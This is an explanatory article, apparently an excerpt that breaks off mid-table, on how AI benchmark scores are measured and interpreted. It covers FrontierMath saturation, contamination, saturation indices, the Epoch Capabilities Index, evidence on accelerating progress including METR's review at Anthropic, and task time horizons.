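A single game or puzzle is weak evidence about a language model, so researchers usually give the model many questions and count the right answers. The score depends on the model, but also on the questions, the answer key and the test conditions, which can all change while the benchmark's name stays the same.

### One benchmark from launch to saturation

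FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public samples, and Epoch tests models on the other 48.

In the test described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and software checks that answer against the key. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a good idea with a slip at the end.

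The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The later scores in the table come from Epoch, except the last, which OpenAI reported for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Date | Model | Score | Problems in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
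| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original, two of them repaired |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected set |

The test changed between the last two rows. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the collection. After people checked the flagged problems, Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) that it had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, or 41 without the public samples. Astra's score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41.

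On 12 September 2026, 量子位 reported that Astra had also solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. By then AI had solved every problem at least once, a slightly weaker result than one model solving all of them in a single run.

The 5% and 97.6% scores are not strictly comparable, but a rough calculation shows how much the correction could matter. Suppose the best model at launch had solved 3 of the 48 problems. If it had failed all 7 of the problems that were later removed, its score on the remaining 41 would be 7%. Suppose also, very generously, that the faulty test had rejected correct solutions from it to all 12 of the corrected problems. Its score would then be 15 out of 41, or 37%, still 61 percentage points below Astra's.

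Epoch also raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and its earlier FrontierMath results had differed from Epoch's. So nobody can state the exact gain on a fixed scale, though most of it must come from better models and the additional computation they now use on each problem.

### Chance, people and the ceiling

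The lowest meaningful score on a test is its *chance level*, the score expected from guessing. It is 25% with four possible answers and 10% with ten, but practically zero on FrontierMath, where the model has to supply the answer rather than choose one. The formula for simple baseline strength can also measure how far a score lies above guessing, if chance is used as the trivial score and 100% as the network's score. A score of 40% is 20% of the way from guessing to perfection on a test with four options, but 33% of the way on one with ten.

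People often compare a model's score with a human score, which depends on who took the test and how long they had. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, human experts scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. This shows only that the model beat experts who had 15 minutes, and they might have done much better with a whole day.

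The same report plots many benchmarks as percentages of a human baseline. On that scale, performance on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The report gives the actual score of GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as about 76%, but the nearly 100% figure is easy to misread as an almost perfect score.

The *ceiling* is the highest score a perfect system could reach, and it may be below 100%. If 5 of the 100 answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes will score 95%.

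When scores are close to 100%, a small gain can mean a large improvement. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, just as going from 80% to 90% does. Someone who checks the model's answers by hand will notice the drop in mistakes more than the five-point gain. On Tier 4, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%, failing about seven problems, while Astra failed one.

With so few problems, though, luck visibly affects the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the original Tier 4 test, but not the same six. Astra's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 87.8%, is four problems and could be due to chance.

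### When is a test saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned saturation into something researchers can calculate. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but the ceiling is still far off, they call it *stagnated*. Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error to expect from a limited number of questions. For a score s on a test of n questions, they estimate the error as:

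SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

They then divide the gap by the combined error of the two scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is 1 if the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers count 0.7 or above as high saturation. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. The combined error is about 0.040, so R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78. If the fifth model scored 80% instead, the index would be 0.002.

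They applied this index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the technical reports of large AI companies, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The 48% share depends on some debatable choices. The usual formula for the error divides by the number of questions, but theirs divides by its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as though it had 100. They did this to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, the two-point gap in the example would be five times its error, and the index would be practically zero.

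When the researchers applied the usual formula to their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% kept the same label on the scale from very low to very high. The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, that scores are near the ceiling. It uses the best existing score in place of the ceiling, so a benchmark where five models are all stuck at 30% would count as saturated. The 29 benchmarks may therefore include some where scores have only stagnated.

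Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though a trend this weak could be due to chance. Larger tests stayed useful longer, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age.

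The study found no measurable reduction in saturation from two popular precautions, keeping questions secret and asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. It included only eight benchmarks with secret questions, however, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

### How a full scale looks like a stall

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show whether they are improving, just as a kitchen scale that goes up to five kilograms gives the same reading for any two pumpkins heavier than that. Someone who followed only that benchmark would conclude that AI had improved for a few years and then stalled, whether or not the models were still getting better.

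In May, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, clearly saturated. The next table shows four models from OpenAI's results on GPQA Diamond and two harder tests. One of the harder tests, Terminal-Bench Science, gives models scientific work to do through a computer's command line.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
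|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% | 97.6% |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on GPQA, but Fable 5.1 does far better on both of the harder tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differ by 1.4 points on GPQA but by 42 on Terminal-Bench Science. Similarly, Stanford HAI notes that the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but nine points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

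Scores that level off well below the maximum are better evidence of a stall, but they need checking too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a forecast that models could saturate it within 12 months. Models gained 30 percentage points in a year, according to Stanford HAI, but did not saturate it. In OpenAI's results from September 2026, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, and three Anthropic models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%.

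Those three scores are close together and far from 100%, which could mean that the models have stopped improving at this kind of question. It could also mean that many of the remaining questions have faulty answers, so the highest achievable score is much lower than 100%. To find out which, someone would have to examine the questions that every model gets wrong, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.

Epoch thinks there is still plenty to measure once models score near the maximum on the classic tests. It recommends that new tests give up at least one convenient feature of the old ones, such as using only text or having answers that are easy to grade. Its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find in the manual the step at which each part was first used. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people can apparently do in under half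 an hour.

### Scores that are too high

*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test questions or answers, so the model may recall an answer it could not have worked out.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model gets a real bug report from a public software project and has to fix the bug. The project's own tests check whether the fix works. The projects and their programmers' eventual fixes are on the internet, so a model may well have read the solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

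The audit also found tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had this fault, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues cite the audit as a case in which scores level off because of the benchmark rather than the models.

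Faulty tests alone make scores too low, but combined with contamination they also favor models that remember the answers. Suppose a test accepts a fix only if the new function has the name the original programmer chose, which the bug report never mentions. A good programmer working from the report will fail, but a model that remembers the original fix will pass. Such problems reward memory over independent work, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

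Companies can also raise their scores through selective reporting. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In a 2025 analysis summarised by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that companies can test several variants of a model there without publishing every result. Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants and luck typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest-rated variant will score about 15 points above its true level on average. For comparison, fewer than 25 points separated the top four companies in March 2026. Meta faced criticism in 2025 for using specialised variants of Llama 4 in this way, and for possibly training on test questions, but disputed the claims.

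News of AI solving famous open problems can mislead in a similar way, because readers rarely hear about the failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) dealt with this by choosing its problems beforehand, taking 68 unsolved ones from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five AI systems each had $300 of computing per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The problems were chosen partly for their difficulty, so the rate on all open Erdős problems might be higher, but anyone who had seen only the successes would probably have guessed much more than 3%.

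The harness can raise a score without any change in the model, as Astra's two results on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. In October 2025 Epoch AI reviewed many runs on the easier tiers of FrontierMath and found that ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, had solved 14 problems, about 5% of the total, that no other model had. The problems aren't meant to be easy to look up, but some can be solved using a suitable result from an existing paper. Epoch allows models to read papers, as mathematicians do.

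### Scores that are too low

A model can lose points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch had encountered the problem on a smaller scale in January 2026, when a fault in its grading software was found to have rejected correct answers from several versions of GPT-5. One of the public sample problems also had a mistake in the question, so several models' answers were correct for the question as written but didn't match the key.

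Claims about faulty benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the scores. The AI Index reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, are invalid, but the true share could be far smaller. The axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", and the method behind the chart flags suspicious questions for experts to review. Precision at 50 normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that really are faulty. If it means that here, the experts confirmed 21 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, and the 42% doesn't describe the whole test.

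Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. Stanford HAI reports that rephrasing them moved scores by 4 or 5 percentage points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro. Asking a model to reason step by step also produced considerably higher MMLU-Pro scores than asking for the answer directly. A tester who gives every model the same plain instruction may underrate some of them.

A model may also reach a limit on time or cost before it finishes. On FrontierMath, a model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit an answer on its next turn, even if it is still working. Technical failures can also lower a score. When Epoch tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, 3 of the 48 problems never went through despite at least ten retries, and Epoch counted them as wrong. The model scored 19%, but would have scored 25% if it had solved all three. For xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection problems affected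 8 of the 48.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Even a clean test with a perfect answer key may not measure what people think it does. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*. A driving test with only questions about road signs would be reliable and easy to mark, but it wouldn't show whether the person taking it could drive.

When a model is tested on long documents, it may answer questions about a novel by working through the text, or it may already know the plot. In 2025 Yang and colleagues introduced a measure that separates the two. Stanford HAI reports that the ranking changed a lot, with one model moving from seventh on the ordinary score to first when only the ability to use long texts counted. The ordinary scores were accurate, but they did not rank the models by that ability, even though the benchmark is named for it.

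Broad names such as *reasoning* make this mistake easier. In 2025 a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, yet the top model on a clock-reading test was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Someone who took the medal as proof of general reasoning ability would not have expected the clock result. Similarly, a project's maintainers might reject a repair that passes every test in SWE-bench.

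FrontierMath Tier 4 has a milder form of the problem. Its questions are at research level, but each has an answer that a computer can check, so a model can find the right number without being able to prove it. Each question is also certain to have a solution. A mathematician working on an open question has neither advantage. Astra's scores of 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on the Erdős problems are both fair measurements, but neither measures mathematical ability in general. No mathematician was known to have solved any of the 68 Erdős problems, so the 3% is better than it sounds.

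### Do scores rise because the tests leak?

Sceptics often argue that test questions end up in the training data, so rising scores show only that models have memorised more of them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to better models and to test data that probably got into the training data, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified confirms that such contamination occurs. If contamination were the main cause, models should do much worse on questions they cannot have seen.

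FrontierMath allows an unusually direct check for leaked solutions, because OpenAI, which funded it, has 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With such small groups, a modest leak could go unnoticed, but a model that had memorised the solutions would have done far better on the problems OpenAI had.

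Anthropic's results support the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, although Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no special access to the problems. Testing could still leak the questions, because they have to be sent to a computer that runs the model. For this reason, Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on another company's servers.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI worried that its models' training data might have included information about these old weaknesses, so it built a second version of the test using weaknesses that became known between June and August 2026.

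| Model | ExploitBench | New weaknesses only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Both models did far worse on the new weaknesses. These may simply have been harder, but prior knowledge of the old ones probably explains some of the drop. Astra's perfect score on the old version did not mean that it could attack any program with a known weakness. Astra still improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring about a quarter higher on the old version and seven times as high on the new one. OpenAI both built and ran this test, so it would be good for an outside group to repeat it.

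On this evidence, leaks can make a score much too high on a public test, so sceptics are right to distrust a high score by itself. But leaks don't explain why newer models also do better on new or secret questions. Open problems are an even stricter test, because there is normally no answer to leak. Astra could have recalled its two Erdős solutions from memory only if someone had already solved those problems without the specialists noticing. This is possible. GPT-5.4 Pro once solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, and it appears to have skipped much of the work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

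## What do many benchmarks combined into one index show?

GPT-6 Astra is so much more capable than GPT-4 that no single benchmark can measure the difference. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. Tests that suited GPT-4 are now too easy to distinguish between the leading models, and GPT-4 would probably score close to zero on tests hard enough to do so.

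When researchers replace an old test with a harder one, they can't directly compare scores on the two. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but it is difficult to say how much harder. If one model scores 90% on MMLU and a later one scores 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, the later model is probably better, but the two percentages don't show by how much.

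*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that one long test with questions of every difficulty measures each level less precisely. A test whose questions are all about equally hard picks up small differences between models near that level but misses differences elsewhere. If 100 questions are instead spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty, each level has only ten questions, and one lucky answer raises the result at that level by ten percentage points.

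### Linking tests through shared models

A *capability index* avoids the problem by estimating one number for each model from its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) used nearly 40 of them at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. Researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula is:

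expected score = logistic( slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty) )

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models get better. With a slope of 0.3, a model 5 points above the difficulty has x = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which gives an expected score of 82%. The same slope gives these scores at other distances:

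| Capability minus difficulty | −10 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

The formula can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a third model took both tests. In the next example, both tests have a slope of 0.3, and the scale starts at the difficulty of test A.

| Model | Test A | Test B | Capability |
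|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 82% | 18% | 5 |
| New | not taken | 82% | 15 |

The middle model's scores place it 5 points above test A and 5 points below test B, so B is 10 points harder than A. The new model is 5 points above B, so it is 15 points above the old model, which is level with A.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded results. For example, in Epoch's data, one version of GPT-5 mini is at 142 on the scale. It scored 78% on a set of mathematics competition problems and 19% on a version of FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 0.3, their difficulties would be about 138 and 147.

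Because the tests are linked, an error in one model's score can distort another's. If a company had trained the middle model on the answers to test B, raising its score there from 18% to 50%, test B would look only 5 points harder than test A. The new model would then drop from 15 to 10, although its own results had not changed. To limit such errors, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for every model, runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards. It also refits the whole index as results arrive, so old values can change slightly.

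### What a point on the scale means

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every value wouldn't change the predictions. Neither would doubling every value and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore had to choose two values to fix the scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The scale has no maximum and no point that represents human ability.

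The difference between two models' scores is meaningful because, on a given test, the same gain in points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The odds are the expected share of right answers divided by the expected share of wrong ones. With a slope of 0.3, a gain of 15 points multiplies the odds by 90. That raises a model's score from 1% to 48% on a very hard test, from 50% to 99% on a medium one, and from 99% to 99.99% on an easy one.

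A straight line on the index, such as a gain of 15 points every year, doesn't mean that models add a fixed number of facts or solved problems each year. Users may notice a huge change in one kind of work and none in another. Epoch AI says that when the index came out, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If that relation still held, a gain of 15 points a year would mean that models could complete tasks about eight times as long each year.

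### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch's scores for four OpenAI models give an idea of the pace of progress. The first three scores come from its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last comes from its September 2026 page on Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

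The index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Scores from four models can't rule out a pause of a few months, but they do rule out a lasting stall that began with GPT-4 or GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a roughly straight upward trend using a calculation that includes no release dates or information about compute, so the rise isn't built into the method.

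OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text for most of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the index's rise between those two models presumably came mainly from training after pretraining.

### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested in April 2026 whether progress since 2023 has followed a straight line or accelerated. Its researchers used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, a mathematics index they built from individual questions, and a similar index from WeirdML, a programming test.

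The researchers tried eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. A flexible curve can nearly always follow known data more closely than a straight line, so a close fit proves little. So they fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. Then they added one more result to the early part and repeated the test.

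The researchers found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics. The best description overall was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The researchers also checked that the result didn't come from companies releasing models more often.

The exception was WeirdML, where one straight line predicted best. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Companies have not focused on this setting in training. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

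The three metrics out of four that support this finding overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent metrics would be. The ECI already includes mathematics benchmarks, so the mathematics index partly repeats the same evidence. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where answers can't be checked this way.

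The forecast depends on the choice of curve. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once, when companies changed their methods, and then continued at a new steady rate, while a curve that keeps bending upwards implies that progress will keep speeding up. On any single metric, several of the steeper curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so the study couldn't determine the growth rate.

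Later results from the public index suggest that progress among the models Epoch could test was still fast but no longer getting faster. Epoch had estimated that the index rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025, nearly twice the earlier pace. Its data up to September 2026 show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Companies have models that outsiders cannot test, and these may be improving at a different rate. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

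Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* explains that this version includes the company's internal tests, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting the index. METR would not be surprised if the actual rate of progress on *well-specified tasks*, those with a clear standard of success, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its staff disagreed, though most of those on the project settled on about two times.

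Judgments about the pace of progress depend heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses their effect in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out, but outsiders can't check their scores.

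### Was AI the cause?

METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimated share of about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's help accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that help, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

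METR is confident that the company did not start increasing its training compute faster, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation. Interviews and surveys are also consistent with AI doubling the pace. Employees said that AI mostly assists people and seldom does research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

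The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer higher spending as an alternative explanation for the faster progress. The finding about training compute limits this explanation but doesn't refute it, because money also buys researchers, data and computers for experiments. A company that hired twice as many good researchers might speed up even if none of them used AI. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of AI use, one would need to know how Anthropic's staff, experiments and spending grew over the same months.

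Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI's help was the main cause, but that some progress also became easier to make. Once researchers learned how to use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, the same effort brought larger gains. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Readers can't weigh these explanations properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its agreement with METR allowed this, and Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the decision makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes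 would give others a roadmap for going faster.

That is a reasonable motive, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. According to the news agency AP, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Its report is therefore better evidence than a company's own announcement, but weaker than a study whose data anyone can reanalyse, particularly on what caused the speed-up.

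### Which tests, and compared with when?

Any index depends on the tests that go into it. If models gained 20 points a year in mathematics and 5 in everything else, an index that gave mathematics four fifths of the weight would rise by 17 points a year, and one that gave it a fifth would rise by 8. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but people can't test everything, and they tend to test what is easy to mark. The ECI can also give a low score to a specialised model that is very good in its own field.

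Anyone who uses a single number also assumes that a better model is better at roughly everything. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* questions this, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It instead gives each test-taker four ability scores. This may describe a model's strengths more accurately, but anyone measuring how fast AI is improving then has four answers and must decide how to weight them. A single scale seems good enough for comparing models, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of general intelligence.

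The bias towards tasks that are easy to check affects the estimate of acceleration more than the estimate of progress. If companies have learnt to train very effectively on such tasks, an index made from them will rise faster even if AI improves at the old pace on work with no clear right answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and that forecasts from the ECI overstate what AI can do in real research. METR lists this bias among its reasons for caution, but it also found that growth in Anthropic's index has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

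Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work, and so improve faster than the leader for a while. If Anthropic improved at the leaders' rate of 14 points a year and also closed a 10-point gap within a year, it would gain 24 points that year. Its speed-up would be 1.7 even though the leaders had not sped up.

Anthropic catching up with other companies could explain part of the change in late 2025, and it would fit the steady pace of the public index. This explanation becomes less plausible as Anthropic nears the lead, because a leading company has nobody to catch up with. By September 2026 its released models were ahead of Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and close behind it on FrontierMath. Similar data from other companies would test the idea directly, since they can't all be catching up with one another.

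The size of a speed-up also depends on the comparison period. METR says that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the company gained 8 points a year then and gains 15 now, which is about 1.9 times as fast. If those years were unlucky and its normal rate was 12, it is now only 1.25 times as fast as normal.

Anthropic's safety policy partly guards against this. The company reaches the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the example, a company whose fastest earlier rate was 12 points a year would have to reach 24, so 15 would fall well short. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works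 at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Anthropic has said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

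## How long a task can AI complete, and how fast is that growing?

METR, the organisation that investigated Anthropic's research, measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Time is a more familiar unit than points on an index, which mean nothing outside that index. Investors and AI researchers watch METR's chart so closely that *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, repeats an only slightly exaggerated joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

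A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, based on their work at METR.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The researchers wanted to put six years of models on one chart, starting with GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. No benchmark covered that range, so they combined three, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest has 66 small software development tasks that take 1 to 30 seconds each. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. The current version of the combined set, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in programming,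 machine learning and computer security.

METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. According to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, these people earned extra pay for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110.

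Next, each model attempts every task six times, with a harness that gives it tools. It can use a generous number of tokens. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = logistic( slope × log₂(horizon / task length) )

This is the same logistic function as in the capability index. When the task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each time the task's length doubles, the number inside the brackets falls by the slope.

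Suppose a model has a horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the number in the brackets is 1.2, which gives a 77% chance of success. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

| Task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The curve also gives the 80% horizon. The logistic function reaches 80% at 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 240 minutes, which is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon is therefore fairly dependable only on tasks of less than an hour.

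Task length predicts success well, even though a long task need not contain any hard steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the results, suggests that models struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. The Tower of Hanoi showed how this can happen, since even a tiny error rate per move makes a long solution likely to fail.

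A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on individual tasks varies. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

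### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown since GPT-4. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 tables. The value and interval for Claude Opus 4.6 are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
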